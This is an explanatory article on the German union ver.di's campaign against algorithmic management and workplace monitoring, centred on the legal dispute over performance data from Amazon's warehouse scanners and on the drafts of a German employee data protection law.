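# ver.di on algorithmic management, workplace surveillance and employee data protection

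## ver.di and the German rules on monitoring at work

ver.di (Vereinte Dienstleistungsgewerkschaft, or United Services Trade Union) is the German trade union for service workers. It campaigns against employers' use of data to control how fast and how well people work, above all at Amazon's German warehouses. It also demands a separate German law on employee data and wants limits on software that selects, rates and schedules staff. No German union has a veto over such technology. What ver.di can achieve depends on European data protection law, on a German statute of 1972 and on works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees inside a workplace and are legally separate from the union.

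### The union

Five unions merged to form ver.di in March 2001. They covered public services and transport, salaried staff, commerce and banking, the post, and the media. Eurofound's *Unified service sector union ver.di created*, an article from the EU agency for living and working conditions, gives a founding membership of 2,991,656 people in more than 1,000 professions. Membership has since fallen by about two fifths. The Walsroder Zeitung's *Verdi-Chef Werneke übt Kritik an Rentenpläne von Arbeitsminister Schweitzer*, a December 2026 interview with the union's chair Frank Werneke, puts it at about 1.8 million, which makes ver.di the second-largest union in Germany.

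Five divisions handle ver.di's bargaining, as shown in a chart in *The German Union System and the Structure of ver.di* (2025), from the union's training arm, ver.di Bildung + Beratung. One division covers finance, communications and technology, utilities and culture. Another covers public and private services, social insurance and transport, and a third covers health, social services, education and research. Commerce has its own division, and the fifth covers post, delivery and logistics. The boundaries can affect pay, because a mail-order warehouse can count as commerce or as logistics, which have different pay scales. Amazon and ver.di disagree about which applies.

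ver.di is one of eight unions in the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB), which has 5.4 million members according to the DGB's *A Strong Workers' Voice*. About a third of them therefore belong to ver.di. The DGB leaves wage bargaining to its member unions and speaks for them on legislation. Internationally, ver.di belongs to UNI Global Union, a federation of service-sector unions. Both bodies publish positions on workplace data, and these are not automatically ver.di's own.

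### Algorithmic management

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do part of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, measuring output, rating staff or setting shifts. In a call centre, for example, software passes the next caller to whichever agent is free, times the conversation and the pause after it, and shows the team leader at the end of the week who was slowest. The records of each agent's speed, output and errors are called performance data.

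The company needs some of these records anyway, since it cannot route calls without knowing who is on the phone. This makes monitoring hard to separate from ordinary business operations. In *Digitale Überwachung und Kontrolle am Arbeitsplatz*, Christl (2021) asked whether growing data collection in companies is leading to algorithmic management. Data that a company first gathered to trace goods or bill customers can later be used to rate the workers involved.

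Some monitoring has no such double purpose. UNI Global Union's *Gemeinsam erheben für menschenwürdige Arbeit im digitalen Zeitalter* (2023) describes call-centre companies that installed monitoring programs in employees' homes, in some cases with cameras running continuously, and delivery vehicles with cameras pointed at the driver. UNI Global Union, a campaigning body, says that these practices occur but does not claim they are the norm.

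ver.di's own objection extends to the public sector. The *PR Wahl Flyer zum Thema Digitalisierung*, undated staff council election material from a ver.di group at Ruhr University Bochum, puts the share of public service employees who experience burdensome control and surveillance as a result of digitalisation at about 50%. As election material it is weak evidence of how widespread monitoring is, but it is a fair guide to the union's attitude. The group treats technological change as inevitable and wants employees to have a part in shaping it. A set of undated slides published by Gelbe Hand, a union-backed anti-racism association, lists ver.di's first positions on AI in the same spirit. The union accepts AI on conditions, among them a named party responsible for each system, strict limits on the purposes it may serve, a prior impact assessment and fixed ways for people to intervene.

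### Union and works council

Employees in Germany have two separate forms of representation, which ver.di Bildung + Beratung calls "two pillars". People join the union individually and pay 1% of their gross income. The works council (Betriebsrat) represents everyone in a workplace, and all employees can vote for it whether or not they belong to a union.

ver.di negotiates collective agreements with an employer or an employers' association, and it can call a strike to get one. A works council may not strike, because the Works Constitution Act (Betriebsverfassungsgesetz) forbids industrial action between it and the employer. Instead, the council has co-determination, a legal right to a say in certain decisions. On some of these, including monitoring technology, the employer cannot lawfully act until the council agrees. If talks fail, either side can call in a conciliation committee (Einigungsstelle),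 with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, whose decision binds both. The usual result is a works agreement, a binding contract between employer and council. Works agreements may not regulate pay or other conditions that collective agreements normally settle, unless the collective agreement allows it. In practice, the union bargains over pay, and the council negotiates most questions of technology.

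Many works council members belong to ver.di, and many stand for election on its lists, but the union cannot give them instructions. A council answers to the whole workforce, including people who dislike the union, and it has to keep working with the employer after a strike ends. It may accept a tracking system that ver.di rejects, for instance in return for a promise not to use the data in dismissals. Council members who ran against the union's list may openly oppose its strikes.

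Many workplaces have no works council, which is a problem for ver.di because only a council can exercise its co-determination rights. The union cannot exercise them itself. Employees have to set up a council themselves, and fewer than one in ten eligible private workplaces have one, though large employers are far more likely to. Public authorities have staff councils (Personalräte) under separate statutes, with similar rights over monitoring technology.

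### Data protection law

An employer who records how many parcels a named worker packs in an hour is processing personal data, so the GDPR applies. Article 6 requires at least one of six legal grounds:

- the person has consented;
- the processing is necessary for a contract with that person;
- it is necessary to meet a legal obligation;
- it is necessary to protect someone's vital interests;
- it is necessary for a task in the public interest;
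- it is necessary for the legitimate interests of the employer or someone else, and the person's own interests do not outweigh them.

To process employee data, private employers rely mostly on the employment contract, on legal obligations such as payroll tax, and on legitimate interests. Consent is a poor basis for monitoring because a worker who fears losing their job can hardly refuse. The Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG), the German statute that supplements the GDPR, allows consent but requires anyone judging whether it was freely given to consider the employee's dependence on the employer.

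Even with a legal ground, the employer must tell staff what it collects, limit the data to what the purpose requires and avoid using it later for an incompatible purpose. An employer that keeps a scanner log to trace lost parcels therefore cannot automatically use it for staff appraisals.

Article 88 lets EU member states adopt more specific rules for employment by statute or collective agreement, including works agreements. Such rules must include safeguards for employees' dignity and fundamental rights, with particular attention to transparency, data transfers within a corporate group and monitoring systems. *Stellungnahme zu Eckpunkten für einen modernen Beschäftigtendatenschutz* (2023), a statement by the German data protection association GDD, summarises the European Court of Justice's position that national rules may not merely repeat the GDPR. *Stärkung der Datenschutzrechte von Arbeitnehmer*innen*,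 published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Social Democrats, argues for fuller use of Article 88. It describes compliance with data protection law at work as deficient, partly because of legal uncertainty.

Germany's main use of Article 88 is section 26 BDSG. Its first paragraph allows an employer to process employee data where this is necessary to decide whether to hire someone, or to carry out or end the employment relationship. German courts read "necessary" as a test of proportionality. They ask whether the employer has a legitimate purpose, whether the measure serves it, and whether a milder method would work equally well. If no milder method would, they still weigh the employer's interest against the intrusion on the employee. A retailer with unexplained stock losses that films its whole staff all day to catch one thief might pass the earlier steps but fail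 the last.

The paragraph is stricter about investigating crimes. The employer needs documented facts that point to a particular employee, and the intrusion must be proportionate to the suspicion. In July 2017 the Federal Labour Court applied an earlier version of these rules to an employer that had installed a program that recorded every keystroke on a work computer and took regular screenshots. The court refused to let the employer use the data to justify a dismissal, because there had been no concrete suspicion of a crime or other serious misconduct when the recording began.

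This kind of test protects employees but gives neither side much certainty in advance. *Datenschutz im Arbeitsverhältnis* (2025), a legal guide from the Bavarian business association vbw, has to deal separately with cameras at ordinary workplaces, cameras at workplaces open to the public and cameras used by detectives. Section 26 itself has also been uncertain since March 2023, when the European Court of Justice ruled on a Hesse state provision that the ministry draft *Beschäftigtendatenschutz Entwurf* (2024) calls parallel to it. If the first paragraph of section 26 cannot be applied, employers fall back on Article 6, where most of the grounds also require the data processing to be necessary.

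The data protection authorities of the German states enforce the GDPR and the BDSG against most private employers, and a federal commissioner supervises federal bodies. They can prohibit processing and impose fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Employees can complain to an authority, sue for damages, or challenge the use of the data in a dismissal case at the labour courts. Authorities elsewhere in the EU have used the same powers to protect workers. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2024), the DGB's research foundation, reports that the Dutch authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber 10 million euros for giving drivers incomplete information about their data and making it hard for them to exercise their rights.

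### The works council's right over monitoring devices

Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the works council co-determination over the introduction and use of technical devices "intended" to monitor employees' conduct or performance. Read literally, this covers very little, because an employer could say that it bought a scanner to track stock and that any information about the person holding it was a by-product.

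The Federal Labour Court closed that gap in 1975, in a case about recorders attached to production machines. It held that a device falls under the rule if it is objectively capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The reasoning is that people who know a machine is recording them come under the same pressure either way, and that an employer's intentions are hard to prove and easy to change. In 1984 the court extended the rule to software that analyses reports employees typed in themselves. In 2016 it applied the rule to a company's Facebook page, because visitors could post comments there about named staff. In 2018 it declined to exempt even an ordinary spreadsheet used to record attendance.

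As a result, nearly any software that logs activity by user needs the works council's agreement. Wedde (2016), in *Beschäftigtendatenschutz*, pointed out that phones, tablets and everyday apps generate masses of personal data, and that most users are untroubled by this even as monitoring at work intensifies. The range of affected tools has since grown, and Grasy, Seibold and Klengel (2024) describe the spread of ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot in companies as a new challenge for co-determination. Employers' associations have long wanted the right narrowed, since a routine update to office software can require negotiation. Their complaint about paperwork is fair, but returning to a test based on the employer's stated intention would remove the council's say over systems that collect performance data as a side effect. The right already has limits. It does not cover a supervisor who watches the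 shop floor and takes notes by hand, because no technical device is involved, and it generally does not cover data that nobody can trace to individuals.

Co-determination gives works councils a right to negotiate over monitoring systems but does not ban such systems. Employer and council typically settle which data the system stores, who may see it and for how long, and whether managers may use it in warnings or dismissals. The law limits what they can agree to. In April 2017 the Federal Labour Court struck down a works agreement that a conciliation committee had imposed at an insurance company. The agreement would have had software record the individual work steps of claims staff throughout their working hours and evaluate them by quantity. The court found that the employer's interests did not justify such a serious intrusion. In December 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that works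 agreements on employee data must meet the general requirements of the GDPR and that judges may review them in full.

The works council has to enforce section 87 itself, because no public authority does. It does this by asking a labour court to stop an employer that has introduced a system without the council's agreement. A council may not use this right if it lacks the expertise to recognise a monitoring system or does not want a conflict.

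### What ver.di can do

Under these rules ver.di has four ways to influence monitoring, and only one of them is fully in its own hands.

ver.di can bargain and strike for collective agreements that include rules on performance data, which Article 88 of the GDPR allows. But strikes intended to force a settlement are the exception in Germany, according to WSI (2026), a report on the strikes of 2025 from a research institute within the Hans Böckler Foundation. Short warning strikes during negotiations are much more common. Strikes also work only where enough employees are willing to walk out, and for most employees pay is a more obvious reason to do so than rules on performance data.

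ver.di's support for works councils is less visible and probably reaches more workplaces. ver.di Bildung + Beratung offers a seminar that teaches council members to identify AI systems in their company, apply co-determination and data protection law to them, and bring in outside experts. The employer pays for this kind of legal training, while ver.di pays for its political education courses. The union can also help employees elect a council where none exists.

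ver.di can represent members before the labour courts and help them approach a data protection authority, but someone whose data is at stake usually has to come forward. If ver.di has at least one member in a workplace, it can itself go to court over the employer's gross violations of the Works Constitution Act, such as persistently ignoring the works council's rights.

ver.di has to lobby for what no employer can grant, above all an employee data protection law. It does this partly through the DGB, which has written its own draft statute. The labour ministry's advisory board examined the case for such a law in BMAS's *Bericht des unabhängigen, interdisziplinären Beirats zum Beschäftigtendatenschutz* (2022). The union cannot strike for this demand, because German courts allow strikes only for aims that a collective agreement can regulate.

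## Amazon: scanners, performance data and strikes

ver.di has been striking at Amazon's German warehouses since 2013. Pay was the first issue and is still the main one, but the union also objects to how Amazon records its warehouse workers' output. The most detailed public account of that recording comes from a court case to which ver.di was not a party. Amazon and the data protection authority of Lower Saxony were fighting over a warehouse in Winsen, near Hamburg.

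### How the scanner measures work

Amazon's warehouse workers carry hand scanners so that the company can track its goods. DFN (2023), the legal newsletter of Germany's research network, explains that the scanners also produce performance data. They record which product a worker puts into which basket or shelf compartment, and software links each step to the worker's profile, giving Amazon a minute-by-minute record of each person's work.

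An employer can turn such a record into a rating with little more than counting. The number of items someone scans in an hour is that person's rate, and an item in the wrong compartment is an error. A long gap between two scans is a pause, but the scans do not show whether the person was chatting or waiting for a blocked aisle to clear.

Heuking's *Unlimited Monitoring of Employees?!* (2023), a law firm's analysis of the judgment, lists how Amazon used the data at Winsen. Managers compared team and individual performance so they could move people to wherever work was piling up. They also used the data to see who needed training, give individual feedback and make personnel decisions, which included ending someone's employment, according to the advisory firm WTS (2023).

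Amazon used the same data for two purposes: moving workers around to keep goods flowing, and giving individual workers feedback and making personnel decisions about them. Most of the legal argument is about whether it needed to use the data for both.

### The ban and the judgment

Heuking reports that Amazon's Winsen site has a working area of 64,000 square metres, employs between 1,700 and 2,200 people depending on the season, and dispatches about 153 packages per minute, or more than 9,000 an hour. Amazon allows about four hours between receiving an order and handing the package to the carrier.

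In 2020 the Lower Saxony authority prohibited Amazon from collecting uninterrupted, minute-by-minute data on the quantity and quality of individuals' work at the site, creating profiles from these data, and using the data or the profiles for feedback talks and process analysis. The order did not forbid the scanners themselves. Amazon sued, and on 9 February 2023 the Hannover Administrative Court, which held part of its hearing in the warehouse, overturned the whole order (case 10 A 6199/20).

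The court applied the necessity test in section 26 of the Federal Data Protection Act and went through Amazon's purposes one at a time.

The court's reasoning on logistics is the strongest part of the judgment. Workers' output varies considerably between process paths in the warehouse, and a backlog in one can delay everything after it. Amazon can prevent this by moving workers, but only if it notices the problem in time. The court therefore accepted that Amazon needed the data in real time. Amazon has four hours to dispatch an order, so a report at the end of the shift would come too late. WTS reports that the court also rejected average figures as a substitute because performance fluctuates too much.

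The court found that the data show which employees need training, both when they are new and later on. It held that managers could give fact-based feedback only with individual figures, and that feedback talks based on aggregated data would benefit neither side. It also saw the data as an objective basis for promotions and other personnel decisions. It compared using the data to decide whether to keep someone on with the performance assessments that judges undergo before they get tenure.

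These arguments are weaker because none of them requires an uninterrupted record. A trainer can spot a struggling newcomer from a few days' figures, and judges are assessed without a count of every file they open. The court showed that individual data can be useful for feedback, but that feedback would seem to keep some value if Amazon measured people for only one week in four.

The court also accepted the storage periods. Amazon kept performance data for three months and the history of feedback talks for up to twelve months, and it compared each worker's performance quarterly.

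The court then weighed Amazon's interests against the intrusion on workers, which it considered moderate. Amazon collected the data openly. It did not record conversations or physical movements, so the data concerned people's work and not their private lives. Only managers who needed the results could see them. The court also found that the system did not put workers under unacceptable permanent pressure, since Amazon also considered other skills and personal qualities in personnel decisions.

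The court's second reason for dismissing the pressure was that the labour market increasingly favours employees, so workers need not live in constant fear of losing their jobs. WTS singles this out as a reason other courts may not follow. This reasoning makes a fundamental right depend on the economic cycle. It also fits Amazon's workforce poorly. The company takes on about 13,000 seasonal workers in Germany, and someone whose contract ends in January has an obvious reason to worry about their rate in December.

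Heuking, a law firm more likely to represent employers than unions, calls the court's standard "extremely generous" and says it conflicts with the position of data protection authorities and labour courts. The clearest contrast is with the Federal Labour Court's 2017 decision against similar recording of claims staff at an insurance company. A delay in a warehouse can hold up later work in a way that a late insurance file does not. This difference helps Amazon, but it supports only the use of the data for logistics. Heuking also warns other employers that they cannot simply apply the decision to their own workplaces, because it depended heavily on the special demands of Amazon's logistics.

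### The works council on Amazon's side

The most awkward of Amazon's witnesses for ver.di were the current and former chairs of the Winsen works council, which supported the data processing. Both told the court that every employee understood that the work process required the data. Other employees testified that they did not find the recording a serious burden, and some said they valued objective feedback and fair personnel decisions.

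DFN points out that this was unusual. The people whose data the authority wanted to protect were not parties to the case and apparently did not see themselves as victims.

This testimony calls for caution, because the witnesses were speaking about their own employer in a case it wanted to win, and people who had left because of the pressure were less likely to be present. But the evidence still has some value, since a works council chair is elected and has strong protection against dismissal. Many workers may prefer being judged by a number to being judged by a supervisor's opinion. Such a system helps a fast worker whose team leader is hostile, though it hurts a slow worker whose team leader is friendly.

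The testimony also poses a practical problem for ver.di. Co-determination is the most direct legal means of restricting the scanners, but the people who held that right at Winsen told a court that the data were needed.

### The authority's reply and the appeal

The state's data protection commissioner, Barbara Thiel, responded the next day in LfD Niedersachsen's *Urteil zur Beschäftigtendatenerhebung bei Amazon Winsen* (2023). She maintained that minute-by-minute recording creates a pressure to perform and conform that outweighs the company's economic interest. Like the court, she also called for clearer legislation.

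LfD Niedersachsen also disputed the finding on necessity in its annual report for 2023. It argued that Amazon could run its logistics with less employee data, and that the GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires this. It also argued that Amazon's other purposes could not justify uninterrupted collection. The report gives little detail about what a system that used less data would look like. One possibility would be to show managers the live throughput of each process path without names, and to examine individual figures only in samples. Managers deciding whom to move do need to know who is good at what, as Amazon would reply, but they can know that without a new figure every minute.

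The authority appealed to the Higher Administrative Court in Lüneburg (case 11 LC 105/23) and expected to win. The appeal was still open when the 2023 report went to press. LfD Niedersachsen's *31. Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, presented to the state parliament in August 2026, covers several other disputes about employee data but has no chapter on Amazon. The authority would probably have mentioned winning such a prominent case, so the appeal is most likely still pending, but it is unclear whether the court has ruled.

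The judgment lost its main legal basis on 8 May 2025, when the Federal Labour Court held that the general clause in section 26 does not meet the GDPR's requirements for national employment rules. This does not decide the appeal, because the Hannover court had added that Amazon's processing would also be lawful under Article 6 of the GDPR, as a legitimate interest. A court would weigh much the same interests under Article 6, but workers would gain a right to object to the processing for reasons arising from their own situation, such as a disability that slows them down. Amazon would then have to show compelling grounds for continuing.

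### The French fine

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, reached a very different result on similar data under the same European regulation. In December 2023 it fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs the company's French warehouses, 32 million euros. Amazon disputed the findings and appealed, so they are the regulator's view of the law.

The CNIL objected to three indicators that Amazon calculated from scans. The first flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the theory that rushing leads to mistakes. The second recorded interruptions of ten minutes or more, and the third recorded those of between one and ten minutes, such as the time between arriving at the site and the first scan. The regulator was concerned that workers might have to justify even very short breaks.

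It did not object to the scanners or to the use of real-time data to manage stock and orders, but it considered it excessive to keep all the detailed data and indicators for 31 days to assess staff and plan work. It thought real-time data combined with aggregated figures, such as weekly ones, would be enough for those purposes.

The Hannover court accepted three months. The facts may explain part of the difference, since accounts of the German judgment describe data on the quantity and quality of work and do not mention separate indicators for idle time. But a record precise to the minute shows gaps in work even without such indicators. The main difference is that the CNIL asked how much detail each purpose required and for how long, while the Hannover court accepted that Amazon needed detailed data for logistics and then let the company use them for nearly everything else. The French approach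 is closer to the GDPR's principle of data minimisation.

### Does Amazon still measure individuals?

In autumn 2026 a delegation from the European Parliament's employment committee visited Amazon warehouses in Mönchengladbach, Dortmund and Katowice. Amazon had cancelled an earlier visit at short notice in 2023, after which its lobbyists lost their access passes to the Parliament. *Wie überwacht Amazon seine Beschäftigten?* (Andersson 2026) is a participant's account of the trip. When the visitors raised surveillance and algorithmic management, managers called it a misunderstanding. They said that Amazon measured work processes, not individual employees, and that it was the supervisor's job to help anyone who fell behind.

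The account is openly hostile to Amazon and paraphrases the managers, so they may have spoken more carefully than it suggests. As reported, though, their answer is inconsistent, because a supervisor who learns from the system that someone has fallen behind is looking at a measurement of an individual.

The answer also conflicts with what Amazon argued in Hannover, where it defended the evaluation of individual performance as necessary. Its case for feedback and personnel decisions depended on having figures for each person. The managers were probably describing the purpose of the system and leaving out what else it records. Amazon may have changed its practice since 2023, or Dortmund and Mönchengladbach may work differently from Winsen, but Amazon has not announced such a change, and having won in court it had little legal reason to make one. Workers could help settle the question by requesting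 a copy of the data Amazon holds on them, which the GDPR entitles them to receive.

A similar public argument followed a few weeks later, when ver.di claimed that Amazon uses digital trackers to monitor its roughly 40,000 German employees at every step of their work. A company spokesman replied that Amazon has no digital trackers, only an industry-standard inventory management system, and that employees can easily manage their workload, according to *Verdi bestreikt elf Amazon-Standorte am Black Friday*, a November 2026 agency report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung.

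Amazon and ver.di each use the word "tracker" in the sense that suits them. Amazon's denial matches the Hannover findings if a tracker is a device that follows a person's body through the building, since the court noted that the company did not record physical movements. Amazon patented a wristband in the United States in 2018 that can locate workers' movements by ultrasound and radio, but DFN knows of no use of it in Germany. If the word also covers systems that record each work step under the worker's name, the Winsen scanners were trackers, regardless of what Amazon calls the software behind them. ver.di's figure of 40,000 employees is the weaker part of its claim, because the court examined one warehouse with about 2,000 people and its findings cannot show that Amazon monitors all 40,000 in the same way.

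### What monitoring does to workers

The Hannover witnesses said that the recording hardly troubled them, but many Amazon workers reported harm from monitoring in a survey that UNI Global Union released in January 2023. The research firm Jarrow Insights questioned more than 2,000 Amazon workers in eight countries, including Germany, for the federation. Of those who answered, 51% said that Amazon's monitoring had harmed their physical health, and 57% said that it had harmed their mental health.

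The survey's large figures are weak estimates for German warehouses. Nobody outside Amazon has a full list of its workers from which to draw a random sample, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer a union federation's survey. The headline figures also combine countries with very different labour laws. Workers with sore backs after a ten-hour shift cannot easily tell how much of the pain comes from the scanner and how much from the lifting. The survey is good evidence that many Amazon workers experience monitoring as harmful, but it does not refute the Winsen witnesses, who may have described their own experience accurately.

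Research at the Leipzig warehouse, one of the first that ver.di struck, is more useful for understanding how such feelings lead to action. Sabrina Apicella's *Amazon in Leipzig* (2016), a study for the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, which is close to the Left Party, examined why some workers there joined strikes and others did not. Strikers objected to working conditions and the way the company treated them, as well as to pay. This suggests that performance control can help a union mobilise workers, though it would rarely be enough by itself to make them strike.

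### The strikes

ver.di has tried to use that discontent. It called strikes against surveillance at Amazon in May 2022, nine months before the Hannover judgment, and the judgment did not lead it to drop the issue. For Black Friday, 27 November 2026, the union called warning strikes at eleven sites: Leipzig, Bad Hersfeld, Dortmund, Werne, Rheinberg, Mönchengladbach, Frankenthal, Gera, Graben, Koblenz and Achim. Winsen was not among them. The strikes formed part of "Make Amazon Pay", an international day of action organised by UNI Global Union.

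ver.di had two demands. It wants Amazon to recognise the collective agreements for the retail trade, which are mainly about pay and would leave the scanners largely as they are. It also wants a separate collective agreement on "Good and Healthy Work" (Gute und Gesunde Arbeit), and this is where rules on monitoring would belong. In announcing the strike, the union listed Amazon's "aggressive" control of its workforce among the physical and other burdens of the job, next to monotonous tasks and heavy loads.

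The strike call, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung reported it, did not specify what the agreement would require on performance data. The Winsen case suggests that the most important terms would be ones that bar managers from using individual rates in decisions about dismissal or contract renewal, shorten the three-month storage period, or limit individual measurement to training. Amazon could accept any of these and still move workers around in real time. Such a precise demand would also be harder to dismiss than a complaint about trackers, because Amazon would have to explain why it needs the particular data.

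Treating monitoring as a health issue has an advantage for ver.di. The Hannover court considered data protection and had to decide whether Amazon's interests outweighed the intrusion. In collective bargaining, ver.di only has to make Amazon prefer an agreement to keeping the present system, even if it cannot prove that the system is unlawful.

After thirteen years of strikes, Amazon has signed no collective agreement with ver.di, on pay or anything else, and the union has won no binding limit on performance data. The company told the delegation from the European Parliament that it prefers to settle matters directly with its employees. On the eve of the Black Friday strike, it announced that its deliveries were more reliable than ever. Andersson reports that critics accuse Amazon of rerouting parcels to other sites when workers walk out. If this is true, a strike at eleven German warehouses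 can cost Amazon money without stopping its deliveries.

Wages are the one area where the strikes may have had an effect. Amazon says it raises them every year and that its average starting wage in Germany is now 16.66 euros an hour. But a company that needs thousands of new workers each winter would have had to raise pay in a tight labour market even without strikes, and there is no good way to separate the effect of the labour market from that of ver.di's pressure.

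## The demand for an employee data protection law

Lower Saxony's data protection authority banned the recording at Winsen in 2020, and six years later the case is most likely still before an appeal court. A judgment that comes after three years is no use to a seasonal worker, and such delays help explain why ver.di wants a separate statute. The GDPR covers every hand scanner and call-centre headset in Germany, but the employer decides first whether recording is "necessary", and a court corrects the employer only if an authority or a worker takes the matter that far. Judges then weigh the facts of one workplace, so the next employer can argue that its case is different.

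A statute could set some limits in advance, such as a ban on recording a named person's work pace all day. Works councils usually have to give something in return for a limit on monitoring, but they would not have to bargain for one already in the law.

### Scandals, failed bills and a European ruling

German legislators have debated an employee data protection law since the mid-1980s but have never enacted any of the drafts, according to *Draft of an Employee Data Protection Act* (2024), a commentary by the law firm SKW Schwarz.

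Public pressure was greatest in 2008 and 2009. Detectives working for the supermarket chain Lidl had filmed employees and taken notes on their private lives. Deutsche Telekom had searched the phone records of journalists and supervisory board members, including employee representatives, to find the source of leaks. Deutsche Bahn had compared data on about 173,000 employees with data on its suppliers to look for corruption. Parliament responded in 2009 by adding a single section to the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG), whose core sentence later moved almost unchanged into section 26.

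A full government bill followed in 2010. It banned secret filming of staff but allowed open cameras for a list of purposes that included quality control. The civil liberties association Humanistische Union objected in *Ein Gesetzentwurf, der seinem Namen nicht gerecht wird* that employers would still judge whether a medical examination of applicants was legitimate. At a hearing in May 2011, it urged the Bundestag to reject the bill (*Stellungnahme der Humanistischen Union zum Beschäftigtendatenschutz*, 2011). The Social Democrats and the Greens had tabled bills of their own. Unions and employers both attacked the government's version, and the coalition dropped it in 2013. The episode is a warning for ver.di that a separate statute can also give employers clear permission for things they previously had to justify.

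Calls for an employee data protection law continued. The data protection authorities called for one in 2014 and again in DSK's *Die Zeit für ein Beschäftigtendatenschutzgesetz ist „Jetzt“!* (2022), a resolution of their joint conference. While Germany was adapting its law to the GDPR, DGB (2016) called a separate statute overdue. In 2020 the labour ministry set up an advisory board under the former justice minister Herta Däubler-Gmelin, and the board recommended legislation in January 2022.

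The European Court of Justice gave supporters of an employee data protection law a new argument on 30 March 2023 (case C-34/21). Schools in Hesse had streamed lessons by video during the pandemic without asking teachers for consent, and the teachers' staff council had sued. The state relied on a provision that let it process employee data where necessary for the employment relationship. The court held that a provision that only repeats the GDPR's general conditions does not count as a specific employment rule under Article 88. National courts must disregard such a provision unless it has another basis in the GDPR.

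The lawyer Cardillo (2025) points out in *Entwurf BeschDG Top oder Flop* that the Hesse sentence is almost identical to the first sentence of section 26(1) BDSG. On 9 May 2023, within weeks of the European ruling, the Federal Labour Court treated section 26 as only partly applicable, and two years later it rejected the section's general clause outright. The European ruling did not concern the separate rules on consent and on investigating crimes. Employers lost little in practice, since Article 6 of the GDPR allows much the same processing. But Germany no longer had a valid general rule of its own on when employers may process staff data.

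### The union draft and the ministry draft

The fullest union proposal is the DGB's *Entwurf eines Beschäftigtendatenschutzgesetzes* (2022), a complete draft law of 40 sections, though ver.di does not necessarily give every clause the same weight as the DGB does. The federal labour and interior ministries first published a paper of key points, in which they promised clear rules for the most important practical cases (BMAS und BMI 2023). In October 2024 they completed a bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung eines fairen Umgangs mit Beschäftigtendaten* (BMAS und BMI 2024).

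The two texts are surprisingly close on performance control. Section 21(3) of the DGB draft bans permanent monitoring of conduct or performance, except where workers' own safety requires it. Shorter checks remain lawful if workers can see them and know their purpose. The ministry draft allows monitoring only briefly, and only for a specific reason or as a spot check (section 18(1)). Longer monitoring requires a danger to life or health or a particularly important business interest, and the employer's interests must considerably outweigh the workers'. Even then, employers may not use long-term monitoring for performance control (section 19(3)). Section 23 also bars employers from reusing monitoring data collected for another purpose to control performance. The ministries considered long-term monitoring for performance control disproportionate in every case. This was a large concession to the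 unions' view, and it contradicts the Hannover judgment on Amazon.

Profiling means using software to evaluate personal characteristics, such as someone's performance or reliability. Section 17(6) of the DGB draft forbids employers to reuse staff data for any kind of profiling. The same sentence bans processing employee data with AI software, apparently without exception. The DGB wrote this before ChatGPT appeared. Read literally, the ban could now stop a payroll department from using an ordinary office program with a built-in AI assistant.

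The ministry draft is more practical here. Section 24 permits profiling if the employer has an important interest that considerably outweighs the workers', but bans software that analyses emotions or uses messages to assess relationships between colleagues. Workers would learn the main criteria and their weighting, and could demand a review of a decision within four weeks (sections 25 to 27). Section 3(2), which is particularly valuable to a union, would bar employers from processing data to predict whether employees will exercise their freedom of association, for instance by joining a union or a strike.

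The DGB and ministry drafts treat consent differently. Under section 10(1) of the DGB draft, consent counts only if the processing is also necessary for the employment relationship, so workers cannot waive protection by consenting. The ministry draft lists cases in which consent can be voluntary, such as photos on the intranet or a birthday list (section 5). It expressly prevents employers from using consent to get round the limits on questions to applicants, but has no such provision for monitoring. An employer might therefore offer a bonus to workers who agree to have their pace recorded, and a court would have to decide whether their consent was voluntary.

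The drafts would also change what happens when an employer uses unlawfully obtained data in a dismissal case. The legal scholar Franzen cites a Federal Labour Court ruling of 29 June 2023, which generally lets employers use footage of deliberate misconduct from open video surveillance even if the monitoring as a whole was unlawful. The court also held that employers and works councils cannot agree to exclude such evidence. A regional labour court in Lower Saxony has since asked the European Court of Justice about the use of unlawfully obtained data (case C-484/24).

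Section 29 of the DGB draft would bar the evidence completely, including data collected in breach of the works council's rights, and would make employers prove that their data were lawful. Section 11 of the ministry draft sets the same general ban, except where the employer's interest obviously outweighs the intrusion. For breaches of works agreements, the parties could write their own ban into the agreement. This option would reverse part of the 2023 ruling and give works councils something useful to bargain for.

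Unlike the DGB draft, the ministries' draft would give works councils co-determination over the appointment and dismissal of the company's data protection officer (section 12). It would also stop works agreements from authorising data processing that the law does not already allow (section 7(2)). This restricts councils but protects workers from a council that is too accommodating to the employer. That protection could have mattered at Winsen, where the works council's chairs defended Amazon's recording.

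For ver.di, the largest gap in the ministry draft is enforcement. Section 34 of the DGB draft would let a union with members in a workplace sue the employer over data protection violations without waiting for an affected worker to come forward. The employer would have to apply the judgment to all comparable cases, and time limits for individual claims would stop running during the proceedings. The ministry draft has nothing similar, so the union would gain better rules but still depend on individuals, works councils and authorities to enforce them.

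The ministries also left penalties to existing law, mainly the GDPR's fines. The DGB draft adds damages, fines, up to two years in prison, and the surrender of profits where an employer has violated the rights of many workers deliberately or through gross negligence (sections 36 to 39). The prison clause covers any violation of employees' rights under the statute, so it would probably conflict with the constitutional requirement that criminal laws define offences precisely.

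### A warehouse worker's pace under three sets of rules

Suppose a warehouse records every scan under the worker's name and keeps the records for three months. Managers use them to move people to busy areas, to give feedback and eventually to dismiss someone whose pace stays low.

| Use of the record | Current law | DGB draft | 2024 ministry draft, if scanning counts as monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
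| Moving people to busy areas | Lawful if necessary and proportionate | Anonymous figures only (section 26(1)) | Named data only for a particularly important interest that considerably outweighs the workers' (section 19(1)) |
| Feedback based on three months of continuous data | Depends on the court's weighing of interests | Forbidden (sections 21(3) and 26(1)) | Forbidden (section 19(3)); brief spot checks possible (section 18(1)) |
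| Using the record in court to defend the dismissal | Often possible, even if the employer collected the data unlawfully | Forbidden (section 29) | Normally forbidden (section 11) |

Current law does not reliably settle the case in the middle row. The Hannover court accepted such feedback, while the French authority found that weekly figures were enough. Both drafts would replace this weighing with a prohibition, though in different ways.

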